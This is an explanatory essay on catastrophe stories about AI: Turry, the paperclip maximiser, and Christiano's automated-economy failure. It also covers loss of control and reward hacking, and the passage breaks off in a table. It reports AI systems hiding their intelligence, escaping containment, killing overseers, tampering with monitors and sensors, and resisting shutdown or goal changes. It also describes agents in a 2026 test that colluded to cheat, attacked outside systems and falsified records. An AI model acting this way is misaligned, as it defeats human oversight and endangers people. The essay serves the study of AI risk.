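# Short stories of accidental AI catastrophe: how useful near-future tools could end in global disaster

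## What these stories are and why people write them

A catastrophe script is a short, concrete story about how an ordinary AI product leads, step by step, to a global disaster. Researchers and bloggers write these stories to make a claim about AI risk specific enough to argue with. The most severe end in existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The following example is invented to show the form.

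> A company sells a calendar assistant that its engineers have trained to raise one number, the share of meetings that finish on time with every participant satisfied. It works well, and within a few years hospitals, ministries, ports and power companies use it to schedule nearly all their meetings. Meetings where people disagree tend to overrun and leave someone unhappy, so the assistant starts postponing them, each time citing a plausible clash or a missing document. When a new disease appears in two ports, the officials who need to argue over closing them can't find a shared free hour for three weeks, and each assumes from the empty calendar that someone else is dealing with the outbreak. The disease spreads to every continent. Power stations and food depots then fail one after another, because their emergency planners fell ill before they could meet to agree who would stand in for whom.

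The story doesn't plausibly explain why no minister intervened. Still, it has the features that set this form apart from other stories about dangerous machines: customers want the product, the product works, and nobody means any harm. Stories of misuse need a villain, stories about war robots start with engineers who set out to build something that kills, and in stories about secret laboratories the public doesn't encounter the machine until it escapes. Here the danger spreads through sales. The ports depend on the assistant because it works well, and each purchase looked sensible at the time, so the police have no culprit and the inspectors have no laboratory to search.

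### The vocabulary

A tool answers when someone asks. A person who asks a chatbot "Where should I order dinner tonight?" gets a suggestion and does the rest themselves. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT Dots* describes an agent handling the same request by browsing several delivery services, filling a basket at each, estimating the tax and tip, and sending back the totals. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Mindermann, Privitera et al., 2025), a survey of the evidence by 96 experts, defines an agent as a general-purpose AI that makes plans towards a goal, adapts over many steps with uncertain outcomes, and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight.

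Delegation means handing a decision or task to an AI system, with or without checking the result. A shop manager who lets software draw up the weekly rota has delegated that task, even if the manager reads the rota before posting it.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what people want. A call centre is meant to solve callers' problems, but it counts calls closed per hour because those are easy to count. An AI system trained to raise that count could do so by hanging up on difficult callers. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure used in training without doing the intended task. Something close to this happens in real systems. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, human raters working under time pressure gave feedback on an AI system's summaries, and training on that feedback made the summaries more convincing but less true. Some contained fake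 quotations that the raters believed were real.

A system has a misaligned goal when it pursues something other than what its makers or users wanted. Suppose a photo app is meant to pick out the best pictures of the children, but its makers trained it on albums from birthday parties. It may have learned to pick pictures with balloons in them. In a laboratory example, researchers rewarded a system for picking up a coin that was always in the same place in a video game. When they moved the coin, the system went to the old spot instead. The calendar assistant's misaligned goal came from a bad proxy. In all these cases, "goal" is a loose word for where a system's behaviour tends, and Bengio and colleagues warn that researchers neither understand the notion well nor observe it directly in general-purpose models.

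A hidden goal is a misaligned goal that does not show in tests, because the system behaves well while someone is watching or while good behaviour serves the goal. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a dog that learns, after being scolded for jumping on the sofa, to stay off it only when its owner is home. As of January 2025, Bengio and colleagues found that researchers had studied deceptive alignment mainly in artificial settings, and that there was little evidence about how likely it was in practice. The story of the calendar assistant does not depend on a hidden goal, since anyone who looked at the assistant's postponements could have seen the pattern.

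### Two ways to lose control

Bengio and colleagues define control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it. They define loss of control as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it, and they distinguish passive from active loss of control.

In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI and then stop overseeing them. Sometimes the decisions are too opaque, complex or fast for anybody to check properly. In other cases people could check but don't, because they trust the system and no rule requires them to. Part of this is what psychologists call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. A company may also delegate more than it would like because it has to keep up with a rival that already has.

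In active loss of control, AI systems act to avoid or defeat oversight, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making it hard to shut them down. A system may behave this way because somebody designed or instructed it to, or because it has a misaligned goal. Most research on loss of control has focused on the active kind that nobody intended, and Bengio and colleagues list passive loss of control among the particularly little-studied subjects.

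The calendar script is a passive story, because any user could switch the assistant off. But the boundary is less clear than the definitions suggest. Suppose a hospital schedules a meeting about replacing the assistant. Its training led it to postpone other meetings where people would disagree, so it postpones this one too. The assistant is now obstructing its own removal, though its goal has not changed.

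Later documents keep the distinction but differ in emphasis. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, limits its chapter on loss of control to active scenarios, mentions passive ones in a footnote, and discusses over-reliance on AI partly under human autonomy. It also defines loss of control more strictly, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that humans may also lose control as AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

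Losing control of a system need not end in disaster. Bengio and colleagues point out that computer viruses have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. They also noted that researchers had described the paths from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". A catastrophe script is an attempt to describe one of those paths in full.

### From Forster to the forums

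Novelists described this kind of disaster first. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live underground, each alone in a room, and a worldwide Machine supplies air, food, music and conversation. Each specialist has mastered part of the instructions, but nobody alive understands the whole. "No one confessed the Machine was out of hand," Forster writes. The faults are small at first. Sighing sounds interrupt the music and the bath water begins to stink, and people complain, then get used to it. When the beds fail to appear, the committee in charge of repairs admits that the repairing apparatus itself needs repair, and the public admires its frankness. Then communication fails everywhere at once, followed by the light and the air. The story matches passive loss of control in nearly every detail, except that the repair machinery drags one escaper back underground.

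In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), small black robots arrive in a town and offer their services for free, under a single directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm". They replace the police and the bank tellers. Because almost anything a person does carries some risk of harm, the robots then forbid most of it, and they operate on the brains of people who resist. Their inventor tries to destroy them and fails. They operate on him too, and afterwards he says he is happy. Williamson wrote the story just after the Second World War, thinking of the atomic bomb and worried more generally about inventions made with the best intentions.

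As evidence about technology, neither story will bear much weight. Williamson's robots owe their existence to an imaginary force called rhodomagnetics, and Forster leaves the cause of the Machine's decay vague. A research group called AI Impacts wanted stories that could stand up to questions. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) set out to collect "concrete plausible future histories" of AI, and it had five purposes:

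- to check that abstract views about the future, extinction scenarios and supposedly safe ones alike, have at least one plausible concrete version
- to develop better intuitions by thinking scenarios through in detail
- to notice themes that keep recurring
- to fill out the range of feasible scenarios, so that a few familiar ones would bias people's thinking less
- to keep a collection that others could use

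The method resembled peer review more than fiction writing. An author drafted a story, asked for comments on its realism, revised it, and repeated this until few objections remained. By October 2021 the group had run two small workshops. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Vignettes workshop*, gave an example of the objections he hoped for at the June event: "Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?" The minister's telephone is an objection of this sort. In a forum notice, also titled *Vignettes workshop*, the organisers, Daniel Kokotajlo and Katja Grace, told participants that they didn't need literary merit or realistic views to begin with, and that they could come only to criticise. For his own contribution, *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, took it as given, wrote 2023 to follow from it, and continued year by year. One reason he gave was that by writing a concrete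 example, an author sometimes finds that a possibility is more or less plausible than it had seemed.

Such criticism can remove a step that no informed reader believes, but it doesn't make the surviving stories a fair sample of possible futures. AI Impacts admitted that it had no systematic way to choose an unbiased selection. A polished story may even do harm if the philosopher Nick Bostrom is right that people overestimate the probability of scenarios that make good stories.

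In an online discussion, someone asked Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), why there were so few of these stories. He offered several guesses. "Anything concrete is almost certainly wrong," he wrote, so authors prefer vaguer accounts that are more likely to be true. It is unclear what anyone does with a finished story, and most researchers have other projects whose benefits they can see. Any detailed story written in a reasonable time will contain a blunder that someone with the right background spots at once. This is demoralising, and critics may take the blunder as a refutation of the author's whole view. The work is also slow and hard. Finally, many of the people most interested in the future of AI expected its abilities to leap so suddenly that there seemed little left to narrate.

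People still asked for such stories despite these discouragements. In November 2024, *Seeking Tangible Examples of AI Catastrophes* (clifford.banes, 2024) asked the Effective Altruism Forum for examples of about 500 words each. The poster sympathised with worries about AI but struggled to picture a catastrophe, and believed that friends and colleagues had the same trouble. Each example was to feature a powerful but somewhat limited AI and answer four questions. What was the product for, and why did people think it worth releasing? What was the misalignment? How exactly did the system come to hurt people in the physical world, and why could nobody stop it? Why would thoughtful designers have missed the problem? The third question is the hardest, and the calendar script is a poor answer to it. One reader replied with a 2022 story by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, but said it was probably too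 long.

*AI Risk Concrete Stories* (Dakara and Pfau, 2024) is a topic page on the forum LessWrong for narratives that make abstract risks tangible. By late 2025 it held 44 posts, though some are essays and one is a news item about a British prime minister. The most developed stories are Turry, about a handwriting machine; Christiano's account of an automated economy; Friendlyface, about a personal assistant; The Production Web, about companies that run without people; and Slopworld and Artificial Escalation, both about tools that people trust too much.

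### What was on sale by December 2026

When most of these stories were written, readers had to imagine the product, but that has changed quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) invited users to have the agent read their calendars or buy the ingredients for a Japanese breakfast. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gave planning and booking travel as an example of what agents could not do. That September, Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can book travel, send emails, sell a car and make payments, according to Revell's *Meta introduces Muse, a personal AI agent* (2026). Republic World's *Meta Launches New AI Agent That Can Access Other Apps* reported that one Meta employee who tested Muse found it so useful in arranging a honeymoon that it became "the third participant".

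OpenAI followed three weeks later with Dots, agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and act without waiting for a prompt. When the company opened them to its $20-a-month subscribers on December 2, Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reported that they can sign in to a user's website accounts and pay for purchases.

Both companies keep a person in the loop at the most important points. Muse asks before it sends an email or completes a purchase, and a separate monitoring agent must approve its access to the internet. A Dot's user confirms every payment, and a Dot with no assigned task may look through connected apps but may not send messages or change anything. These checks do not catch everything. Republic World reported that before the launch, a Meta tester asked Muse to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday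 party, and the agent got around its guardrails and exposed private photos. This is one internal report of a fault in a test, far from a catastrophe, but an innocent request to a helpful product still harmed the user.

These tools also become more useful as they get more access, which pushes users to delegate more. In Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent*, Meta's Vishal Shah says people have to "get more and more comfortable with giving it access to more". Muse already completes, without asking, tasks that Meta considers low-risk. Few actions look less risky than moving a meeting, and OpenAI advertises scheduling meetings as one of the jobs Dots can do, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. Dots are on by default in the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organisations. A hospital or a port authority could therefore buy something like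 the calendar assistant today, though its habit of postponing every quarrel, and the consequences of that habit, are still fictional.

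## Turry, the handwriting machine that takes its task literally

Tim Urban published the story of Turry on his blog, Wait But Why, in 2015. It is part of a long essay on superintelligence, an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. Urban had always found films about evil robots unrealistic, since people build the robots and could presumably unplug them. He wrote the story to show what the researchers he had been reading worried about instead.

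Robotica, a startup with 15 employees, is developing Turry, a machine with a mechanical arm that writes notes on small cards. Companies will want it for marketing because people are far more likely to open a letter that seems to be written by a human. Turry practises by writing "We love our customers. ~Robotica" on card after card. It photographs each card and compares the picture with thousands of samples of human handwriting. The card is rated GOOD if it matches closely enough and BAD if it doesn't, and Turry learns from the ratings. The engineers have also given Turry a written goal, which begins "Write and test as many notes as you can, as quickly as you can" and includes constantly improving its accuracy and efficiency.

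The handwriting is terrible at first and starts to look believable after a couple of weeks. Turry also gets better at improving itself, and devises a way to scan its samples three times faster. The engineers load some books and articles into it so it can learn English, and they come to enjoy talking to it. They routinely ask what they could give it that it doesn't already have. It usually asks for more samples or memory, but one day it asks for a large library of casual English so it can write with the slang and loose grammar of real people.

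The internet would supply that quickly, but Robotica, like every AI company in the story, has a rule against connecting a self-learning system to it. Competitors are racing to build the same product, Turry seems far below human intelligence, and the engineers can always unplug it again, so they connect it for an hour anyway.

A month later everyone in the office starts coughing, and five minutes after that they are all dead. By the end of the day everyone else on Earth is dead too. Within a year Turry has turned large parts of the planet into solar panels, paper, pens and copies of itself. Stacks of cards a mile high cover the rest, each card with a message that Robotica loves its customers. Turry then starts building probes so that it can write more cards on other planets.

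Urban then explains that the engineers had missed that Turry was already superintelligent when it asked for slang. It was playing dumb because people who suspected the truth would have taken precautions, and it picked that request because it could predict how the discussion in the office would go. During its hour online, it copied the essential parts of its code to other computers and tricked hundreds of people into carrying out small pieces of a plan that none of them knew about. At the end of the plan, machines too small to see released a poison at the same moment all over the Earth's surface. Urban insists that Turry did not hate people, but felt about them roughly as people feel about their hair when they have it cut.

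### The argument under the plot

Without the plot, the case in Wait But Why rests on five premises.

1. The machine has an open-ended goal. However many cards it has written, one more is better.
2. It has no other values, so a human life counts only as a help or a hindrance to writing cards.
3. It improves itself rapidly, until it can outwit and overpower everybody.
4. Its makers let it out of isolation once.
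5. Some subgoals, such as staying in existence and gathering resources, are useful for almost any goal, including this one.

The conclusion is that the machine will kill the people who might switch it off, and will use the Earth's material, including their bodies, to make cards.

The premise about subgoals is the least obvious of these. Researchers call such subgoals instrumental, because they matter only as a means to something else. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro expected advanced systems to protect themselves, keep their goals intact, improve themselves and acquire resources unless somebody specifically counteracted these tendencies. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch the coffee. It can't do that if it's switched off, so it has a reason to keep itself running even though nobody gave it survival as a goal.

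Turry also has a reason to keep its goal from being changed. Bostrom (2003) gave roughly this argument in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A system whose top goal is X judges every option by how much X will result, including the option of turning itself into a system that wants Y. A system that wants Y will probably produce less X, so the original system declines. An engineer who plans to rewrite Turry's goal is therefore as much of a threat to Turry as one who plans to scrap the machine. Russell and his collaborators later described a way around this problem. A machine that is unsure what its user wants, and that treats the user as the authority on the matter, has a reason to let the user turn it off.

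However, a subgoal can be useful without being worth every sacrifice. A handwriting machine that depends on people for electricity and paper, and would lose a fight with them, gets more cards written by cooperating. Survival and resources become reasons to kill everyone only when the machine is so powerful that seizing what it needs is easier than asking for it. The conclusion therefore depends on the power described in the third premise, while the speed mostly explains why nobody at Robotica noticed. A rise over twenty years would give people far more chances to notice and correct the problem, though they might miss those chances if the machine hid its intelligence throughout.

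The open-ended goal also matters. If Robotica had asked for only 10,000 cards, Turry would have had far less reason to take over the planet. It would still have had some, because a machine that maximized its certainty of having written exactly 10,000 could keep recounting them forever.

Urban spends several paragraphs explaining why giving the machine other values is not an easy fix. A system told to make people happy might put electrodes in their brains. One told to keep them safe might imprison them at home, much as Jack Williamson's robots do. Bostrom worried about a subtler failure, in which people choose a world that looks desirable but turns out to have permanently lost something essential. The story could therefore still end badly even if the second premise were false as written because the machine valued something besides cards.

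Urban's argument hardly depends on the hour Turry spends connected to the internet, although the whole plot does. He says that a superintelligence that failed to talk its way out would have found another route, perhaps one that no human could imagine. Bostrom had already suggested that a superintelligence confined to a text screen might persuade its keepers to release it. The story is a little misleading because readers are likely to conclude that Robotica should have kept to its own rule, when Urban believes the rule would probably have failed anyway.

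The size of the company, the handwriting, the probes and the choice of weapon are incidental details, but the weapon hides a weakness in the plot. For a month, thousands of separate plans go forward "without a hitch", many of them carried out by people who don't know their purpose. No parcel goes astray, and no laboratory technician calls to ask what an order is for. Urban's only explanation is that Turry is superintelligent. Anyone who doubts that intelligence alone can make plans work so reliably in the physical world can challenge the story here.

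### Paperclips and prime numbers

Turry's closest predecessor is the paperclip maximiser. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that artificial minds need not share human motives. A superintelligence might be content to serve humanity, he wrote, but it might equally have an arbitrary goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and resist with all its might any attempt to change that goal. Later he imagined well-meaning programmers making a big mistake in designing the goal, with the result that first the Earth and then growing portions of space are turned into paperclip factories. He gave little more detail than this. Urban added the startup, its competitors and the broken rule to the story, and these show how sensible people might come to build such a machine, which Bostrom had not addressed.

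Bostrom's paper is also more hopeful than its most famous example suggests. He thought superintelligence could end disease and poverty and help ward off other dangers, and he concluded that the overall risk would be lowest if people built it, with great care, as soon as possible.

In an older example, Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that a program designed to settle the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers for the job. Bostrom retold this on a larger scale in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his version, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the machine converts the whole solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing.

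Unlike the other two goals, Minsky's has an end, because a proof is finished once someone has found it, while there is always another card to write. All the damage in his example comes from what the machine does while trying to solve the problem. The premise that the goal must be open-ended is therefore somewhat stricter than necessary. A goal that a machine could in principle complete is also sufficient, provided it is hard enough and nothing limits the resources the machine may use.

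### What happened when AI proved the hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann posed the problem in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose zeros (the inputs where the function equals zero) determine how the primes are spread among the whole numbers. He proposed that all the zeros relevant to the primes lie on a single vertical line.

In the summer of 2026 an employee of Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, came close to setting up Minsky's experiment. Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis and left the mathematics to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Asked to try again, it spent a day and a half directing about 60 subagents, copies of itself that worked on parts of the task. Sumner mostly sent encouragement like "keep going". Claude never proved the hypothesis. Scientific American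 reported that it quickly gave up and turned to a related question, what share of the zeros lie on the line. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% do, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. It then offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, completed the full proof that November with an internal version of Claude. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reproduces part of Alpöge's letter about how they did it. They started from an argument by the mathematician Stepanov that settles a version of the problem in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method relies on how many times over a function vanishes at a point. Differentiating the function tests this, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had combined two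 ideas in a simplified setting and guided Claude to the corresponding situation for the primes. There they tried to imitate the missing ingredient with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested using √X links for a sum of length X over the primes and their powers. Alpöge wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me".

The work took about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge released the result on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that they ran several independent checking programs on an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files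 contained malicious code. Alpöge says he doesn't yet understand all of the argument.

An AI system took the leading part in solving Minsky's problem without taking over the solar system. This does not refute Minsky, because he described what would follow if a machine cared about nothing except the proof and had the power to seize the Earth. Neither condition held in November.

Beyond that conditional, the example also suggested that giving a very capable machine a very hard problem is a natural way to cause the disaster. That suggestion now looks weaker. The computers people already had were enough. OpenAI's work on another famous problem, concerning the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, was larger but also took less than a week. It used roughly 10,000 agents for about 88 hours, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Claude's conduct in the summer didn't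 look single-minded either. If anything, it was too ready to stop, and a person had to keep it going. Anthropic suspects that Claude picked up its pessimism in training, from what people have written about the difficulty of open problems and the limitations of AI.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis does, however, support the premise about rapidly growing power. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for decades, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI" because people had named it in advance. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but comes from a process that might reach it. He expects the methods to carry over to anything that can be definitively tested, including better AI. The timing gives him some support. Professional-grade forecasters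 had put the chance of AI or anyone else solving one more of the seven Millennium problems, which include Riemann, by the end of the year at 10%, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050.

Understanding AI also raises a less alarming possibility. The ability that solved the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, and the same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. Turry's plan required deceiving hundreds of strangers and organising deliveries around the world, which is closer to planning a wedding than to number theory. The proof doesn't show whether a model with one kind of ability would also have the other.

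### Do today's models have one fixed goal?

Urban assumed that a machine's motivation is whatever its programmers put in. This assumption has aged worse than anything else in the story. Developers train a model like Claude to predict an enormous quantity of human writing, then train it further to follow instructions and behave acceptably, without ever typing in a final goal. Such a model can explain that a card saying "We love our customers" is meant to please customers and serves no purpose if they are dead.

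A system can understand people without caring about them, and Turry understood them better than they understood themselves. But training on human text gives a model human habits as well as knowledge, including unhelpful ones like losing heart over a hard problem, and later training shapes what the model does. A system trained this way is unlikely to have only one value, and very unlikely to have a single value as peculiar as a preference for handwritten cards.

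Instructions also change, so a model that writes greeting cards at nine o'clock may be told to cancel the order at ten, and it generally does both without objecting. Its task comes from the user and ends with the conversation. Meanwhile, many copies of the same model are working on other tasks for other people, and none of them has spent a month on one plan as Turry did.

Bostrom limited his argument that a mind will protect its goal to systems with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identified top goal. He noted that it needn't apply to humans, who have many competing drives and may not have a top goal at all. He recommended building superintelligence with the explicit structure because he thought that if it started out friendly, it would stay friendly. Developers have since taken a different approach, and their models look more like humans in this respect. This makes a machine like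 Turry less likely, but it also removes the guarantee Bostrom hoped for.

The story also depends on Turry taking its written task literally, but nothing in the training Urban describes would make it do so. Turry's goal is written in words, but GOOD and BAD ratings shape its behaviour. A machine trained this way might well end up pursuing the ratings themselves, and the easiest way to collect a million GOODs is to photograph one good card a million times. That would be reward hacking. Such a machine might still resist being switched off, but it would have no use for paper stacked a mile high.

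The reply to all this is that we should look at agents rather than chatbots. Developers now train agents on long tasks by scoring the outcome and strengthening whatever behaviour led to a high score. Some habits help with nearly every long task, such as getting more computing power, keeping access and preventing interruptions. Training across thousands of different tasks could strengthen these habits until they no longer depended on any one task. An agent that runs for months and keeps its own notes also has more opportunity to settle into a stable aim than a model that starts afresh with each conversation. Claude needed somebody to tell it to keep going, but persistence is profitable, so a company selling a research assistant would naturally want to train that weakness away.

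An incident at OpenAI lends this reply some support. In August 2026, researchers from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated a test in which OpenAI had mistakenly given its agents tasks they could not solve honestly. More than 1,200 agents set up an unauthorised message board and coordinated their cheating on it. Hundreds broke out of the environment meant to contain them and attacked another company's systems. They also falsified records of their work because they believed an automated examiner would read them. Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the investigation, was struck by how hard the agents had worked to get better internet access just because it might be useful. She described their outlook as "we should increase our capabilities, our knowledge, our freedom of action".

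The agents were real systems pursuing subgoals that nobody had written into their instructions, which is Urban's premise. The case also makes the existence of many copies less reassuring, since these copies cooperated, and some gave up their own working environments to pass information to the others. It is weaker evidence for a fixed goal, because the agents were trying to pass tests that OpenAI had set them, which is very different from having an aim that lasts from one task to the next. Ordinary testing might not reveal such an aim, however, and this difficulty is central to the story of Friendlyface.

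But the goal of Minsky's machine only had to last as long as the job. Claude's main effort in the summer lasted a day and a half, and a person at the keyboard could have told it to stop. If a company trains an agent never to give up and then gives it a problem that takes a year, the company will have reproduced the goal in Minsky's example fairly closely. The company's protection will then depend on what else the agent values and how little it can seize.

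## Christiano's automated economy, where every measure looks good

In Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a whole economy of AI systems pursues goals that most people would approve of, such as paying shareholders, keeping cities safe and making sure nobody has cause to complain. Turry, by contrast, has one peculiar goal, and nobody who understood that would have built it. Christiano's failure is "outer" because the fault lies in what training rewarded. The systems learned that faithfully, but training could only reward results that somebody measured.

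The story opens in an economic boom. AI systems run factories, warehouses and building sites, help to write code, and choose investments with the help of audits by other AI systems. Solar farms and truck fleets appear so quickly that investors can't tell whether they are in a bubble, but they don't want to miss out. American defence officials no longer know what a war would look like, so their priority is for the boom to go as fast in the United States as in China. At this stage, an engineer can still look at a factory design and see why it is good.

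Before long nobody, including the engineer, can judge whether a new robot gives up too much robustness to save money, or whether a forecast of electricity prices makes sense, so people judge by results. Amazon pays its shareholders, the products sell, account balances rise, and American cities survive in elaborate war games.

Some of these results turn out to be false. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and the client finds out when trying to withdraw it. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output and reports an excellent quarter that doesn't reflect any actual revenue. In one war game, the drones let the enemy take a city, then corrupt the city's outgoing communications so that everything appears fine.

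People fix all three problems by measuring better. Advisers' training now includes a large penalty for any fraud that comes to light later, so they learn to avoid anything that someone will eventually recognise as fraud. Corrected audits replace the original figures, and satellites also watch the city. People then audit the auditors and put cameras in their offices in case somebody threatens them. If anyone tampers with one camera, a hundred others will record it.

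These repairs work, and people have beautiful new homes, better health and better education. But the economy becomes impossible to understand. Most factories make parts for other factories. Chief executives can discuss their companies only because AI assistants supply the talking points, and academics study the new machines much as biologists study an organism. In a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano gives another reason why people stop understanding the economy. Today a person who deploys an AI system often has to understand the field it will work in, but AI can take over that task too.

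At one point drones become so hard to trace that they could steal, kidnap and extort without any legal person being held responsible. New regulations solve this before it becomes serious. Nobody really understands them, but there are many more cameras and the streets are safe.

The watchdogs, AI systems that look for trouble and explain it to people, are the last safeguard to fail. Their early warnings lead to real reforms. Later they can always produce a frightening story, true or not, so people stop listening. An auditor trained to be sceptical always reports a problem it can't demonstrate, while an ordinary one always reports that all is well. Investigators who take a factory apart find huge numbers of components and can't tell what they are for.

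Then the systems for detecting problems break down, "in a way that leaves no trace on any of our reports". Machines corrupt or destroy the sensors, seize the data centres and replace the training data with "images of optimal news forever". They stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, and the reports still look perfect when everyone is dead or powerless.

A system trained to produce good reports can do so by improving the world or by controlling the instruments that measure it. It does better by working honestly as long as people can catch it tampering, but once they can't, tampering is easier, because changing what a camera records is simpler than changing a city.

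Christiano didn't offer this story as his forecast. In it, alignment is harder, society more competent and the outcome worse than he expected, and he guessed that the story lay around the 10th to 20th percentile on each. He doubted that real societies would be so unified, and thought AI might be committing widespread fraud much earlier. He also assumed that every system would keep pursuing what its training rewarded, though some might acquire hidden goals like Friendlyface's. The story covers roughly three years from the point where the world becomes "kind of weird". He thought a much slower version would be significantly less scary, because people would have time to solve the problems.

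### Getting what can be measured

The underlying idea comes from an earlier post, Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019). Its first part begins with a voter called Bob. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whichever works. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice has to rely on understanding rather than trial and error, because no quick measurement will show whether Alice would help to create the society Bob wants.

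Machine learning is best at trial and error, so Christiano expects AI to get much better at persuading Bob than at helping him. The same gap exists between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and between raising someone's reported satisfaction and giving them a good life. If AI steers a police force by complaints and surveys, the force will start by catching more burglars. Eventually it will find that hiding its failures and discouraging complaints are easier ways to improve the figures.

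Companies and governments have chased crude figures for centuries, though, and most people have become richer and healthier in the meantime. Christiano answers that people also thought and argued about the future they wanted, and corrected the figures when pursuing them led to bad results. He expects such reasoning to become increasingly weak relative to machines that improve by trial and error. The historical record can't settle this prediction, because the machines are new.

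For the loss to be permanent, something must also stop people from turning back once they notice that the measures no longer match reality. Christiano suggests two obstacles. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily, a pressure that is the main subject of *The Production Web*. Educated people will also honestly disagree about whether anything is wrong, since they really will be getting richer. The later story implies a third obstacle, that after a generation of automated engineering nobody may remember how to run a power grid without it.

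Carl Shulman, a researcher who debated the post with Christiano, found this middle stage unstable. He argued that people with fairly well-aligned AI would immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to undo harms such as social media that manipulates its users for clicks. If they had already lost the ability to undo such harms, they would go on to lose nearly everything. He therefore thought that the long, comfortable decline Christiano describes would hardly happen, and that the outcome depends on whether people can still use their AI systems to find out what other AI systems are doing.

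### What the repairs leave behind

Good repairs can end up making things worse. Suppose a bank runs 1,000 automated advisers. Of these, 900 are honest, 90 commit crude frauds that an audit finds within a year, and 10 commit subtle frauds that no audit finds. The bank audits them all and scraps the 90. This cuts the share of dishonest advisers from 10% to about 1%, a real improvement. But the bank's records now show no fraud, because audits miss all the fraud that remains.

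Now suppose the subtle cheats report twice the returns of the honest advisers, and each year the bank copies its advisers in proportion to their reported returns. The ratio of cheats to honest advisers starts at 10 to 900 and doubles every year, so the cheats are in the majority after seven years. The audits did not cause this, but they removed the crude cheats whose exposure might have persuaded the bank to change how it picks advisers. Christiano similarly argues that society may get no medium-sized warnings if it deals well with the small ones.

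*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) summarises a real experiment that produced part of this pattern. Baker and colleagues (2025) used a monitor that read an AI model's written reasoning and could detect reward hacking in programming tasks. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward. Under strong optimisation, the models kept cheating but hid their intent in their written reasoning. According to Vaid, other researchers found in 2026 that models also learn concealment when only their final actions are penalised, and that the concealed cheating carries over to tasks they haven't seen before.

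This supports Christiano's middle chapters, in which the machines learn from better measurement what people can detect. Monitoring can still help. The monitor worked until it was used in training, so a developer can keep one check out of training and use it only to detect problems. In the story this is hard to sustain, because people have every reason to train away each fault the check finds.

### The best of 10,000 plans

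Choosing by a flawed measure only sometimes goes wrong, and simple arithmetic shows when. Suppose an AI system draws up 10,000 plans for a factory and keeps the one with the highest score. Each plan's score is its true value plus an independent error. Across plans, the true values and the errors each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The highest of 10,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.85 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.85 × 1.41, or 5.4. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of the winning score, and the winner's true value is about 2.7.

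The score is twice the plan's true value, but the factory's owners have still done well. A plan picked at random is worth 0 on average, and even with a perfect measure they would have found one worth only about 3.85. Searching a million plans would get them a more valuable one.

The result changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that extreme errors are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. If the errors follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, scaled to keep the standard deviation at 1, most are smaller than before and a few are enormous.

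| Plans searched | Winner's score, normal errors | True value | Winner's typical score, heavy-tailed errors | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | about 15 | about 0.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | about 67 | about 0.06 |

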